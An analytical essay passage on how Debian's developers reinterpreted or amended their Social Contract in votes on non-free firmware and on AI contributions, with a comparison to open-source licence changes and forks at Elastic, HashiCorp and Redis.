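In August McIntyre proposed a resolution to put non-free firmware on the official installers and normally enable it wherever the computer needed it. He did not propose to amend the contract. Simon Richter asked whether the words "100% free" made an amendment necessary. Another developer said they didn't, because Debian already kept non-free files in its archive without calling them part of the system, and he saw no difference between that and copying them onto an installer. Debian therefore already had a way to reinterpret the contract that would need only a simple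 majority.

Others preferred to change the text, and some of the discussion was about how little to add. When the project leader suggested including advice to software vendors, Bdale Garbee objected that the contract should state Debian's commitments to its users "and then stop". The amendment put to a vote added one sentence to the end of the fifth clause, allowing official media to include firmware that is "otherwise not part of the Debian system" for hardware that requires it.

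Developers chose between six options and the default. The counts come from Debian's *General Resolution* (2022).

| Option | Amends the contract? | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| One installer, with non-free firmware | Yes | 289 | 63 |
| One installer, with non-free firmware | No | 264 | 91 |
| Offer a wholly free installer as well | Yes | 311 | 42 |
| Offer a wholly free installer as well, less prominently | No | 291 | 63 |
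| Permit non-free installers next to the free one | No | 306 | 51 |
| Keep official installers wholly free | No | 135 | 197 |

The first two options had the same policy on installers and differed only in whether they changed the contract. In a direct comparison, developers preferred to change it by 229 to 72. This is unusually clear evidence about motives, because people who wanted the firmware could have had it without changing the contract, yet three-quarters of those with a preference chose the option that needed a larger majority. Debian had begun to keep individual votes secret that March, so fear of being named can't explain the result. McIntyre wrote in *Firmware again* (2022) that he had first favoured leaving the contract alone, but that others had convinced him during the debate that it should be updated too.

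In the simple model, an organisation reinterprets its charter when that is easier than amending it. Debian's developers evidently felt that reinterpreting theirs without acknowledging it had its own drawbacks. Amending it was not very difficult either, since 82 per cent of those who took a side supported the amendment, and blocking it would have taken 34 more opponents.

If both amendments had failed and members had ranked the remaining options the same way, the option to offer two installers without amending the contract would have won. It beat the option to offer a single installer without an amendment by 170 to 158. Debian would still have offered official installers with non-free firmware, so the 3:1 rule decided whether it could change the contract's wording but had little influence on whether it could change its practice.

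The rule also did not protect the wholly free installer. The amendment that kept one had the broadest support on the ballot, at 311 to 42, but it lost to the single-installer amendment, 169 to 163. Both had passed the 3:1 test, so six votes decided a question that mattered a great deal to people who wanted to download only free software.

One of them was Simon Josefsson, who had proposed the option to keep official installers wholly free. In *coping with non free debian* (2023), he argued that Debian had sustainably produced a completely free operating system up to its eleventh release and had now given up that goal. This fairly describes what most new users download. But the current *Debian Social Contract* (2022) still has the heading "Debian will remain 100% free", and the new sentence is consistent with that heading only because it treats the firmware as outside the system. The leaders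 of the imaginary mapping project made a similar move when they called their closed component an "add-on". But Debian's developers wrote the exception into the promise itself, where anyone who relies on the promise can see it, so the outcome counts as an amendment.

### The proposed ban on AI contributions, 2026

Both of these votes were about how far to apply an existing promise, but in 2026 some developers tried to create a new one. That February, Lucas Nussbaum circulated a draft resolution to allow contributions made with the help of generative AI. An early respondent warned that a vote would be premature and "extremely divisive -- even schismatic". By August there were eight options.

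Matthias Geiger's option would have added a sixth clause to the Social Contract, banning direct contributions written "with the use or assistance of" large language models. The ban would have covered Debian's own packaging, software, documentation and websites, but not programs that Debian merely packages. Geiger's reasons included the unclear copyright status of the models' output, its errors, the burden on volunteers who review it, and the load on Debian's servers from AI companies' data collection.

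Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) gives the result as 144 votes for the ban and 257 against. The ban needed a 3:1 majority, which would have taken 771 supporters against 257 opponents, and only 425 people voted. It would also have failed under a simple majority.

The ballot offers a rough comparison between putting a ban in the contract and putting it elsewhere. Before the vote closed, Verhelst (2026), in *Programming and GR 2026 002*, noted that changes to the contract are deliberately hard to reverse, and that a ban in the code of conduct would be likelier to reach its required majority. The code of conduct ban did better than the contract ban but still failed, by 176 to 230. Another option, "Debian is created by humans", would have prohibited AI output as a direct contribution while letting people use AI for research and criticism. It needed no amendment and reached its required majority,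 by 213 to 192, but lost to the eventual winner by 139 to 251. Because these options also differed in what they prohibited, the results can't show how much of the gap was due to the contract.

The winning statement, "Responsible Use of Generative AI", beat the default option by 281 to 126 and defeated every rival. It neither endorses nor prohibits generative AI tools, holds contributors responsible for whatever they submit, and leaves disclosure voluntary. Help Net Security, in *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*, observed that Debian had added no new check and had mostly restated its reliance on human review. The statement also lets Debian change its position without another general resolution.

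That may be sensible when circumstances are changing quickly. Verhelst thought the current state of AI "disastrous" but saw no technical reason it had to stay that way, so he wanted any statement to allow for improvement. Hertzog (2026) writes in *Debian's General Resolution on AI and LLM* that he would make the technology disappear if he could, but he ranked all three bans below "None of the above". He expected some developers to leave if Debian banned AI and others if Debian accepted it.

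None of the six outcomes fits this case well, because the contract contained no promise about AI. Geiger argued that AI contributions already violated Debian's founding documents, partly because their copyright was uncertain. On that view, the result was a reinterpretation. But no accepted reading of the contract had excluded such contributions before, and the winning statement left Debian's licensing rules in force. The episode is better described as a failed attempt to create a founding promise. A majority of voters did not want this promise, so the vote provides little evidence about how the 3:1 rule works when a majority does want a change.

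### Did the promise hold?

A sceptic can make a strong case that the contract expressed what most developers wanted, and that they overrode it as soon as they wanted something else more. They set aside the promise of a wholly free system by 339 to 45 when it threatened to delay a release, and wrote an exception to it by 289 to 63 when it stood in the way of working hardware. The 3:1 rule stopped neither change. The votes of April 2004, July 2004, 2022 and 2026 would each have had the same winner if a simple majority had been enough and everyone had ranked the options in the same way.

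A defender would point out that the developers never gave themselves general permission to include non-free software. The 2004 exception covered one release and then expired. The 2022 exception covers firmware on official media for hardware that needs it, and the same resolution requires the installer to tell users what it has loaded and, where possible, let them disable it. Each exception took weeks of public argument, and anyone can look up the vote. The rule may also have kept the proposals narrow, because someone who needs three-quarters of the votes has reason to ask for as little as possible. The single sentence adopted in 2022 fits that explanation, but Garbee's wish for a short contract would also explain it.

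Both accounts are partly right, because they concern different people. The contract was a weak restraint on the membership as a whole. Large majorities got what they wanted within a few months, and the evidence that the 3:1 rule moderated their demands is only suggestive. The contract did much more to restrain the people who ran Debian from day to day. In 2004 Towns wanted to release Sarge, had the practical power to do so, and had already been exempting firmware and manuals. After the vote, he concluded that the text left him no choice, and he waited for the members to decide. In 2022 McIntyre thought it would be useful to add the firmware to the official installers, but he could not do so without putting the question to about a thousand people.

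That restraint depended on officials who took the wording seriously and on members who could overrule them. A less scrupulous release manager could have released Sarge on schedule by announcing that "free" still meant "free software", as the word "editorial" in the title implied.

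## Who decides what a founding document means?

In 2004, only Debian's full membership had clear authority to correct a release manager who read the Social Contract too loosely. Under Debian's constitution, the project secretary runs votes and settles disputes about the constitution, but nobody has the same job for the contract or the Debian Free Software Guidelines (DFSG). In December 2008 the secretary interpreted those documents himself, and his reading determined which resolution won.

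### Firmware without source code

The dispute was about the firmware that the Linux kernel contained for many devices. This firmware was often a "blob", a file of numbers that a device can run but people can't easily read or edit. The Debian Free Software Guidelines require a program to include its source code, and most blobs came without any.

In 2006, before releasing version 4.0 (Etch), Debian had to decide what to do about the blobs. One option gave priority to a timely release and let Debian ship the kernel's firmware as long as this was legal and the firmware's licence complied with the DFSG. The secretary, Manoj Srivastava, required only a simple majority for it. A rival option declared a "special exception" to the source code requirement, and he ruled that it needed a 3:1 majority. According to Debian's record of the vote, the first option passed by 271 to 42, while the exception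 fell short of 3:1, with 199 to 111. The exception also lost to the first option in a direct comparison, by 196 to 110, so the ruling did not change the result.

Two years later the problem returned with version 5.0, code-named Lenny, this time with six options. The counts against the default, "Further discussion", come from Debian's tally.

| Option | Effect on Lenny | Majority needed | For | Against | Support |
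|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reaffirm the Social Contract | Delay it until the known problems are fixed | 1:1 | 117 | 226 | 34% |
| 2. Allow proprietary firmware | Release it | 3:1 | 224 | 129 | 63% |
| 3. Allow violations of the DFSG | Release it | 3:1 | 204 | 145 | 58% |
| 4. Let the release team decide | Release it, in practice | 3:1 | 194 | 153 | 56% |
| 5. Assume blobs comply with the GPL unless proven otherwise | Release it | 1:1 | 191 | 160 | 54% |
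| 6. Drop the source requirement for firmware | Release it | 3:1 | 180 | 169 | 52% |

Voters preferred option 2 to every other option on the ballot, including option 5, which it beat by 171 to 105. But 129 people opposed option 2, so it needed 3 × 129 = 387 supporters. It had 224 and dropped out. Options 3, 4 and 6 dropped out for the same reason, and option 1 dropped out because most voters opposed it. That left option 5, which won even though voters preferred options 2, 3 and 4 to it.

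The choice between a simple majority and 3:1 matters only for proposals with between 50 and 75 per cent support. All four options that Srivastava placed under the 3:1 rule had support in that range. If he had placed them under simple majority, option 2 would have won. One official's view of what counted as an amendment therefore changed the outcome, even though nobody had amended the founding documents or the voting rules.

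### Declining to look

Options 2 and 5 differed only in their last few words. Option 5, which Srivastava had proposed himself, repeated the 2006 condition that the firmware's licence must comply with the DFSG. He thought Option 5 needed only a simple majority because of this condition.

The reasoning depends on the GNU General Public License (GPL), the copyleft licence that covered many of the blobs. It defines source code as the preferred form for modifying a program. A few engineers might write firmware as raw numbers, in which case the numbers would be the source. If a manufacturer released a blob under the GPL, Debian could presume that the blob complied unless someone showed that the manufacturer's engineers had worked from something more readable.

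Srivastava did not claim that this was likely. He described it as turning "a blind eye", and thought the only alternative was to change or supersede the founding documents. In *Debian goes to the polls*, a report for the Linux news site LWN, Corbet (2008) pointed out that option 5 mentioned the GPL only in its title. A voter who read only the resolution would have found a promise to ship firmware, but no explanation of why that was compatible with a wholly free system.

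Of the six outcomes, this is closest to reinterpretation, but it is an odd example because everyone could still agree that programs must include source code. Debian chose not to find out whether these programs did. An organisation can avoid almost any factual condition in its charter this way, without defending an implausible reading of the words.

The missing condition mattered in principle. Srivastava argued that option 2 would have let Debian ship anything it could legally distribute, including Nvidia's closed graphics drivers. The omission probably mattered much less for the Lenny release. Garbee (2009) announced in *Results of the Lenny release GR* that the release could proceed with the kernel packages already in the archive, which option 2 would also have allowed.

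A slightly stricter ruling could have delayed Lenny, even though voters rejected a delay by 226 to 117. If option 5 had also needed a 3:1 majority, every option would have failed and "Further discussion" would have won. Srivastava had agreed with a developer who thought that Lenny would then have to wait, because the release team had no power to ignore violations of the contract. Josselin Mouette objected that it was "very convenient" to combine this reading with a 3:1 requirement for the alternatives. Critics of the secretary thought that "Further discussion" would leave the release team free to carry on.

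### Is acting against a promise the same as changing it?

Debian's constitution requires a 3:1 majority for the "supersession" of a founding document. Srivastava thought this rule covered any resolution to act against such a document, unless its proposers made clear that it was a non-binding statement of opinion. He read option 4, for example, as a declaration that Debian would be wholly free except when a handful of officials thought otherwise. If a simple majority could authorise that, members could ignore a promise whenever they lacked the votes to repeal it. One developer who agreed with the 2008 rulings thought the mistake was letting the 2006 resolution pass with a simple majority.

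Russ Allbery, a long-standing developer, replied that the 3:1 rule should apply only when a resolution explicitly changes or supersedes the text. He argued mainly that the secretary lacked the authority to decide whether option 4 conflicted with the Social Contract, because the constitution let him interpret the constitution but not the contract. By requiring 3:1, the secretary had assumed an answer to that disputed question. Allbery suggested taking the proposers' word on whether they meant to supersede anything.

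Allbery accepted that founding documents have no "Platonic True Meaning" and that in any particular vote they mean whatever a simple majority decides. Matthew Johnson answered that this made the 3:1 majority required to change them "nonsense". Allbery disagreed. Changing the words would still take a 3:1 majority, and until then they would strongly influence how people voted, because all the developers had agreed to follow them. Anyone who wanted a firmer guarantee would have to name a person or body to decide what the documents meant.

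Steve Langasek, who had managed the Etch release, said more bluntly that he saw no plain English reading of "supersession" that covered resolutions whose proposers denied any wish to override the founding documents. But he admitted that he had not objected to similar rulings in earlier votes and had endorsed one of them. He added that those rulings, unlike this one, had not changed the results.

Neither rule works well for every option. Option 6 declared that firmware "does not have to come with source", while the DFSG state that a program must include source code, so it is hard to call the option anything but a change, whatever its proposers intended. Option 4 mostly expressed trust in the release team's judgement, so the case for requiring a 3:1 majority was much weaker. The critics were probably right about who had the authority to decide, but Srivastava found a real weakness in their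 alternative. If proposers can choose which majority they need by how they label their proposal, the 3:1 rule constrains only people who are candid about what they are doing.

### The secretary resigns

Srivastava was also a participant in the dispute, having proposed option 5 and sponsored options 1 and 2, and some developers accused him of arranging the rules to suit himself. Corbet thought honest interpretation was more likely, since options 1 and 5 conflicted and someone trying to rig the vote would have had little reason to back both. The 3:1 requirement Srivastava imposed on option 2 also counts against the accusation, because it defeated a proposal he had sponsored.

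Still, an option Srivastava had written won because of a ruling he had made. Hertzog (2008), in *Release Lenny GR*, was sure that Srivastava believed he was doing the right thing, but no longer trusted him to do the job. Hertzog called the vote the worst since he had joined Debian, complaining that the ballot had misleading titles and mixed several questions. The project leader, Steve McIntyre, had privately asked Srivastava to delay the vote until he had fixed its problems, but Srivastava started it anyway.

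In *Why the gr_lenny ballot is the way it is*, Srivastava (2008) conceded that the ballot was "a mess" but defended keeping the options together, arguing that separate votes on related questions would let people vote strategically. He resigned as secretary on 18 December, with more than a week of voting left. In *I hereby resign as secretary* (2008), he wrote that he was beginning to see that the ballot was wrong, but that his critics had saved their best arguments until after the vote started. He also said that the project no longer trusted him and that people had told him they were organising a petition to expel him. Bdale Garbee became acting secretary, and the result stood.

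Ian Jackson, who wrote Debian's original constitution, agreed with much of the criticism but thought the 3:1 rule itself had caused the problem. In *Purpose of the Constitution and the Foundation Documents* (2009), Jackson explained that he had designed the constitution to settle who makes each decision and had made little attempt to constrain what they decide. He considered the founding documents "too vague and woolly" to serve as law. But once members had made them hard to change, some people inferred that they must be binding, and the secretary went from refereeing procedure to judging the project's aims. Jackson thought this was far too much for one person.

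He considered four remedies. He thought that removing the 3:1 protection would never get enough votes, and that rewriting the documents to make them clearer was hopeless, because his earlier attempt to replace the DFSG had set off an enormous quarrel. An elected committee of interpreters would be a "nightmare", and he asked how anyone would defend it from a majority of the voters, which is close to Levinson's question about why powerful people obey judges. He thought the only workable remedy was for developers to interpret the documents for themselves in their own work. Members could still overrule them, but several votes had endorsed what the developers responsible for the work were already doing.

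### A narrower office

Debian adopted none of these remedies. In November 2021 Allbery proposed a broader reform of how the project prepares votes, and members passed it in January 2022 by 180 to 24. Most of it concerned timing, but one of its stated aims was "clarifying the discretion extended to the Project Secretary". The secretary decides the order of the options and their ballot summaries, and may ask proposers to draft the summaries. An option needs only a simple majority unless it has an explicit supermajority requirement. The reform also replaced "Further discussion" with "None of the above", partly because the old name implied more than rejecting the other options.

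Kurt Roeckx, the secretary during that year's vote on firmware in the installer, saw his powers differently from Srivastava. He did not think he could keep an option off the ballot, or impose a 3:1 majority on it, just because he suspected a conflict with the Social Contract. But he thought he might have to declare the vote void if such an option won. Another developer found this hard to reconcile with the voting system, which could drop an option that failed to reach its required majority. Gunnar Wolf accepted Roeckx's reading but urged him to warn people early, so that Debian would not repeat the surprise of 2004.

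In early September, Roeckx warned that he would probably find the original proposal invalid. It let users disable non-free firmware only "where possible", so in some cases the system might require a non-free component, which the contract forbids. He asked the proposal's supporters to change the text or persuade him that it was valid.

This warning weakens the inference that developers amended the contract in 2022 because they disliked silent reinterpretation. Some may instead have feared that the secretary would annul the version without an amendment, and at least one ranked that version below the default for this reason. In the simple model's terms, Roeckx had made reinterpretation harder. He could not change the required majority, but by giving his view before the vote, he gave people who wanted the firmware time to choose a safer route.

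Debian's secretary therefore has clearer powers of interpretation than in 2008, but the office is not an independent court. The project leader and the current secretary jointly appoint the next secretary for a one-year term. If they disagree, the developers choose. The constitution still does not specify who decides what the founding documents mean.

### Where is the source code of an AI model?

The DFSG were written for programs that people type. A machine-learning model is a large set of numbers, called weights, computed from training data. A company may publish the weights under a licence that lets everyone use and change them, while keeping the data secret. Whether such a model includes its "source code" depends on what one thinks source code is for. If source code is what someone needs to rebuild the program, it includes the training data. If it is what people change to get different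 behaviour, the weights may be enough, because developers often adapt a model by training the existing weights a little further.

In April 2025 the developer Mo Zhou proposed a general resolution that adopted the stricter answer. Under the proposal, a model released without its original training data or training program would not comply with the DFSG, whatever its licence, so it could not enter the main part of the archive. Eight developers sponsored it.

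Others drafted an alternative titled "Training data is not source code". In discussion, Stefano Zacchiroli distinguished a version that relied on information about the data from one that depended on whether people could modify the model in practice. Allbery doubted that requiring training data was practical unless Debian was willing to stop packaging software that uses machine learning, which would fit badly with its wish to be a universal operating system. Storage was another difficulty, since some datasets are far larger than anything Debian normally distributes. One developer who thanked Zhou for the proposal wrote "There are battles we can win", recalling Debian's part in getting the owner of Qt, a widely used graphics library, to change its licence in 2000.

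Thorsten Glaser wanted stricter rules than Zhou did. Glaser's *Counter-Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on (AI) Models* (2025) would have required developers to train a model only on works they had obtained and used legally, and to honour every work's licence. It would also have treated anything written with a model's help as no freer than the model. When Glaser resubmitted the proposal in February 2026, another developer objected that it would exclude the Linux kernel, the Python interpreter and everything that depends on them.

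Even the proposals meant to settle the meaning of the DFSG needed interpretation. In *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*, LWN reader geofft (2025) noticed that Zhou's text did not say whether the data had to be in Debian's own archive or just publicly available. Jackson thought it obviously had to be in the archive, which surprised geofft. A public dataset might also have a licence that forbids commercial use, which the DFSG would not accept, and the training program might run only with Nvidia's proprietary software. Passing Zhou's proposal would have left someone to decide all of these cases.

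Zhou withdrew the proposal, so the members never voted on it. Their vote in August 2026 concerned only contributions made with AI and did not answer the question either. The decision therefore still rests mainly with the developers who package models and the team that admits new packages, which is close to the arrangement Jackson preferred.

In practice they have been cautious about large models. Pappacoda (2025), one of Zhou's sponsors, explained in his November 2025 talk *why you cannot apt install an llm yet* that large language models were too big for Debian to retrain. He also asked whether it was fair for only a model's author to know its data. But he pointed out that not all AI models are language models, and Debian's archive already contained some models when Zhou made his proposal.

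### A new definition instead of a new reading

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source, faced the same problem. OSI adapted its Open Source Definition from the DFSG, so that definition also assumes that a program has source code. OSI wrote a separate document for AI rather than decide what the old one implied. By its own account, it wanted a wide public discussion because a single person had drafted each of the earlier definitions. It released the Open Source AI Definition in October 2024, after a process involving over 100 participants from 27 countries.

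An open-source AI system must come with its weights, the code used to train it and the code used to prepare the data. OSI's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* summarises the rule on data as requiring the complete training data or, when distribution is not possible, information detailed enough to reproduce it. What a developer must release therefore depends on how "not possible" is interpreted. A hospital may be legally unable to publish patients' records, while a company that copied millions of books may only find publication dangerous, but both could say they cannot release their data.

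BigDATAwire's *OSI Open AI Definition Stops Short of Requiring Open Data* (2024) described the lack of an open-data requirement as a gap that someone would eventually have to fill. OSI's chair, Carlo Piana, defended the process as "well-developed, thorough, inclusive and fair". In the Q&A published with *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, OSI argued that AI systems are not simply programs, and that nobody had known the preferred form for modifying one until OSI asked.

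Josh Triplett, a critic of the definition, replied that OSI had "corrupted the term Open Source". Developers could now train a model on other people's open-source code, ignore the code's licences, and still call the result open source. A proposal on OSI's forum, *Welcome diverse approaches to training data*, offered a compromise in which developers could use proprietary data if they gave others the right and the means to modify the system to use only open data. Version 1.0, which OSI's website still presented in August 2026, contains no such condition.

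Wide consultation probably made the definition better informed, but it could not give OSI power over companies that ignore it. Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer who writes about software licences, argued in *OSI AI* (2024) that OSI had little leverage over the term once new technology and new money were involved. Debian is in a stronger position because it controls an archive and can refuse a model that meets OSI's definition, whatever its developer calls it.

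### Why deadlines favour the lenient reading

Debian's disputes over firmware repeatedly became urgent just before a release. LWN's *Debian votes to move forward with Lenny release* (2009) noted the pattern, and Bruce Perens, who had drafted the Social Contract, explained it in a comment on the article. To make the kernel free, someone had to change each driver to load its firmware from a separate file, then package those files in the non-free area. Few people wanted to do this tedious work, so much of it was unfinished when the next release was due.

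By then, a strict reading would have delayed the release for everyone, while a lenient one required only a sentence in a resolution. In 2008, voters preferred, by 281 to 46, releasing Lenny with proprietary firmware to delaying it. Many of them may have cared about free firmware and wished someone had removed the blobs a year earlier, but it was too late for that. The exceptions for Sarge, Etch and Lenny each covered a single release, but together they let Debian keep shipping such firmware for years.

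Perens himself thought firmware running entirely inside a device raised no significant problem under the DFSG. His view is a reason not to assume that the founders read the DFSG strictly, or that every lenient reading departs from their intent.

Debian has so far had little reason to decide whether to accept large AI models, because it can publish a release without them and they stay out while the question is open. That could change if programs that many people rely on stop working without a model whose training data is secret. OSI had less to gain from waiting, because companies could keep calling their models open source while it deliberated.

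## Does the threat of a fork hold leaders to their promises?

Debian's developers can overrule their leaders by voting. Most people who depend on an open-source program have no vote, but its licence lets them copy the code and continue developing it without the people in charge. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described how the possibility of leaving can discipline an organisation. People who are unhappy can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Leaders have more reason to listen to complaints from people who could leave.

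Hirschman became interested in exit because of a case in which the threat of losing customers failed to improve service. Nigeria's state railway gave poor service even though lorries competed with it for freight. The customers who cared most about service switched to lorries. This made life easier for the railway's managers, because those customers would have complained the loudest and public money covered the railway's losses.

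A fork is an unusually powerful form of exit because the people who leave can take a copy of the product with them. Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, quotes the software engineer David Wheeler, who compared it to a parliamentary "vote of no confidence". Unlike a government that loses such a vote, though, the leaders of a forked project stay in charge of it, and they keep everything the fork's organisers can't copy and everyone who can't be persuaded to join the fork.

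In the simple model, a leader who is thinking of breaking a promise would compare the gain, G, with

p × L,

where p is the probability that breaking the promise provokes a lasting fork, and L is what the leader would lose if it did. The threat is enough to deter the leader if p × L is greater than G. L may be large if the project depends on outsiders' work. If the people who leave contributed little, L may be close to zero, and it may even be negative if the leader is glad to see them go.

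### What a fork can take

In *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks*, Robles and González-Barahona (2012) counted a project as a fork only if it had a new name, its own branch of the code, its own infrastructure and a new group of developers. The code is easy to copy because modern tools give every developer its full history, but bug reports and mailing lists are harder to copy. The original project also keeps its trademark, servers and customer contracts. It benefits, too, from manuals, courses and other companies' products that refer to its name.

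The two researchers searched the English Wikipedia in August 2011 and found 220 forks. The most common motive was technical disagreement, with 60 forks. Another 29 came mainly from a wish for more community-driven development, and 24 from legal issues such as licences. People have therefore forked projects over many kinds of dispute, and only a minority of the forks could have been about a broken promise.

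The survey gives outcomes for 218 forks, but 44 of those continued a project that its developers had abandoned or seemed likely to abandon, so they were hardly a punishment. Of the other 174, the fork and the original both survived in 95 cases (55 per cent), only the original survived in 30 (17 per cent), and only the fork survived in 21 (12 per cent). Neither survived in 19 cases, and seven forks merged back into the original.

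These figures give leaders reason to take the threat of a fork seriously, although forks mentioned on Wikipedia have probably done better than most. The figures do not show how often a fork makes leaders behave differently. Robles and González-Barahona did not record whether the original project changed its conduct, and they could not count the forks that leaders prevented by giving way, which would be the best examples of the threat working but leave little trace.

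### Who can change the licence?

Licensing promises are good tests because everyone can see when a company breaks one. Some projects, however, are unable to break such a promise.

Edge (2023), in *HashiCorp, Terraform, and OpenTF*, compared HashiCorp and the Linux kernel as two extremes. HashiCorp makes Terraform, a program that sets up servers and other computing infrastructure from written instructions. The company required all outside contributors to sign a contributor licence agreement that let it offer their work on any terms it chose. The Linux kernel has no such agreement, and tens of thousands of people and companies hold copyright in it. Edge considered it "effectively impossible" to change the kernel's licence, and noted that this could one day be a problem for Linux.

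However, scattered copyright does not protect a project by itself. IanKelling (2021), in a reader comment on LWN's *Elastic promises "open"—delivers proprietary*, pointed out that permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 already let anyone combine the existing code with new code under closed terms. A company can therefore close future versions of an Apache-licensed program without a contributor agreement. Linux is much harder to close because it has many copyright holders and a copyleft licence. Terraform's licence, the Mozilla Public License, was also copyleft, but only for the files it covered, so HashiCorp needed its contributors' permission.

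HashiCorp's contributor licence agreement (CLA) gave the company permission to relicense contributors' code. *Introducing a CLA to Open Source Contributions* told contributors that HashiCorp was committed to a true free and open-source licence and was "not interested in exotic licensing schemes". The agreement was in place by December 2018, when a blog post, *no more cla* (2018), warned that such agreements legally allowed HashiCorp and similar companies to close the code. Contributors who signed had given up their power to stop HashiCorp from breaking its promise. Anyone could still fork the last open version, because relicensing does not revoke earlier releases, as *Real and Imagined CLA Overreach* (2023) points out.

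### Elastic, 2018–2024

Elastic makes Elasticsearch, a program for searching large collections of data. In February 2018 it announced that it would publish the source code of its paid features, but under a proprietary licence. In *Doubling Down on Open* (2018), Elastic assured users that code already under the Apache licence would stay under it, and added, "We will remain an open source company." According to AWS's *Stepping up for a truly open source Elasticsearch*, Elastic wrote on another page that April that it had not changed the licence of its Apache code "and we never will". AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, is not a neutral source, because it sold Elasticsearch as a service in competition with Elastic.

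On 14 January 2021 Elastic announced that the next version of its program would no longer use the Apache licence. Users could choose between the company's own licence and the Server Side Public License (SSPL), which requires anyone who sells the program as a service to publish the code of the systems they use to manage it. Neither licence meets the Open Source Initiative's definition. Elastic explained in *Doubling down on open, Part II* that cloud providers were profiting from the program without contributing back. The company presented the breach of its earlier promise as a continuation of the same policy by reusing the title of its 2018 announcement. AWS reported that Elastic had also added a footnote saying that "circumstances have changed" to the page with the promise.

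In *Elasticsearch does not belong to Elastic*, DeVault (2021) was furious on behalf of the program's 1,573 contributors and denied that Amazon was ruining Elastic. But few of those contributors could have hurt Elastic by leaving. AWS announced a fork within a week of the license change and launched it in April as OpenSearch. Foster found nine people who had worked on Elasticsearch in the year before the change and later on OpenSearch, and five of them were Amazon employees.

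In August 2024, Elastic added the AGPL as a third licence option, which made Elasticsearch open source again. The AGPL is a copyleft licence that also covers online services, so a company that runs a modified version for its customers must offer them the source code. The next month, AWS transferred OpenSearch to the Linux Foundation (Linux Foundation, 2024).

### HashiCorp, 2023

On 10 August 2023 HashiCorp moved future versions of Terraform and its other main products from the Mozilla licence to the Business Source License. People could still use the code commercially unless they offered a product that competed with HashiCorp's own. Each version would switch to the Mozilla licence after four years. LWN's *HashiCorp's license change* (2023) reports that HashiCorp also changed the introduction to its contributor agreement. The old text said the agreement would help to keep projects under "Free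 and Open Source licenses", and the new one referred to "source code-available licenses". In the comments on the article, readers argued about whether the old introduction had been legally binding.

The response was close to a controlled test of threatening a fork. Companies that built products on Terraform published a manifesto asking HashiCorp to restore the open licence and threatening to fork the program if it refused. OpenTofu, the project that resulted, reported that over 100 companies and 400 individuals had pledged time and resources. HashiCorp did not restore the licence, and on 25 August the group announced that it had created the fork. Linux Foundation (2023) announced in September that it had taken on the project.

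The organisers made a very clear threat to fork Terraform and carried it out, but they had little that HashiCorp needed. Foster counted 31 regular contributors to OpenTofu in its first year, and none of them had contributed to Terraform before. Employees of one company, Spacelift, wrote over half of the added lines. The fork evidently did not destroy HashiCorp's value, since the company agreed in April 2024 to sell itself to IBM for $6.4 billion. Terraform still had the restrictive licence when the sale closed in February 2025.

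### Redis, 2018–2025

Redis is a database that keeps information in a computer's memory so that websites can retrieve it quickly. In August 2018 the company behind it restricted the licence of some add-ons, and people worried that it would do the same to the core program. The company reassured them that the core program "is BSD and will always remain BSD", referring to a permissive licence (Redis, 2018). Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis, also wrote that it would remain BSD licensed. He stepped down as its lead maintainer in 2020.

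Redis dropped the BSD licence on 20 March 2024, for much the same reasons as Elastic. The company said that "in practice, nothing changes" for developers. Eight days later, a group of its outside contributors launched Valkey, a fork under the old licence, with the support of their employers and the Linux Foundation. On 1 May 2025, the company released Redis 8 with the AGPL as an additional licence option, so the program was open source again.

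Foster works for CHAOSS, a project that measures the health of open-source communities, and compared who wrote the code before and after each of the three licence changes. The figures below count commits, which are recorded changes to the code.

| | Elasticsearch | Terraform | Redis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits by the company's regular contributors, year before | 92% | 82% | 28% |
| Commits by regular outside contributors, year before | 1% | 1% | 54% |
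| Regular outside contributors, year before | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Regular outside contributors afterwards | 2 | 2 | 0 |

"Regular" means at least ten commits for Elasticsearch and at least five for the others. The later figures cover a year, except for Redis, where they cover six months. The shorter period makes five commits harder to reach, but the drop to zero is still striking. A few of the twelve made between one and three commits after the change, probably to finish work they had already started. Valkey had 29 regular contributors in its first six months, 18 of whom had previously worked on Redis.

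Commits leave out a lot of useful work, such as answering questions and planning. Foster also chose only cases where someone had created a fork, although companies had relicensed about 18 projects in this way since 2018 and most of those changes produced no lasting fork. Still, the data show that a fork can draw away most of one company's outside developers and almost none of another's.

### Did the forks cause the reversals?

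Elastic denied that it had backed down. It wrote in 2024 that it had changed the licence "knowing it would result in a fork", and that "while it was painful, it worked". Amazon's service had carried the Elasticsearch name, which Elastic said confused customers. The fork needed a new name, so Amazon renamed the service, and Elastic then felt safe enough to return to open source. On this account, Elastic wanted Amazon to leave, and L was negative.

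Companies seldom admit mistakes, so this explanation should be treated with some suspicion. But Elastic was already saying something similar in 2021, when it wrote that it would have preferred to collaborate but was glad that the fork and the new name would end the confusion. Elastic also went three and a half years without giving way, and it would probably have acted sooner if losing contributors or goodwill had been unbearable. The transfer of OpenSearch to the Linux Foundation came 18 days after the reversal, so it could have prompted the reversal only if Elastic knew about the plan in advance.

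The evidence that a fork caused the reversal is stronger for Redis. Its managers reversed course after 13 months, having lost every regular outside contributor. The chief executive, Rowan Trollope, said then that the 2024 licence had achieved its aim, since Amazon and Google now maintained their own fork, but that it had hurt the company's relationship with its community. Admitting that harm went against the company's interest, so the admission is more believable than Elastic's claim of success. Sanfilippo had also rejoined the company in late 2024 and argued for an open licence, so the pressure came from inside the company as well as from the fork. Nobody can tell whether his arguments would have succeeded without Valkey.

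The forks may also have led to the reversals by removing the benefit of the restrictive licences. Once Amazon had its own version of a program, a licence that stopped it from using the original gained the owner very little. If so, G fell, and a company could become open again without having suffered much. This explanation would fit Elastic and the first half of Trollope's statement. It fits HashiCorp less well, since the company kept its restriction even though many of Terraform's competitors had moved to OpenTofu.

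Neither company that returned to open source restored the licence it had promised to keep. Elastic had promised the Apache licence and Redis the BSD licence, both of which let competitors build closed products on the code. Both companies returned under the AGPL, which attaches conditions that many cloud providers would rather avoid. At most, the forks forced these companies to make a different and somewhat less generous promise.

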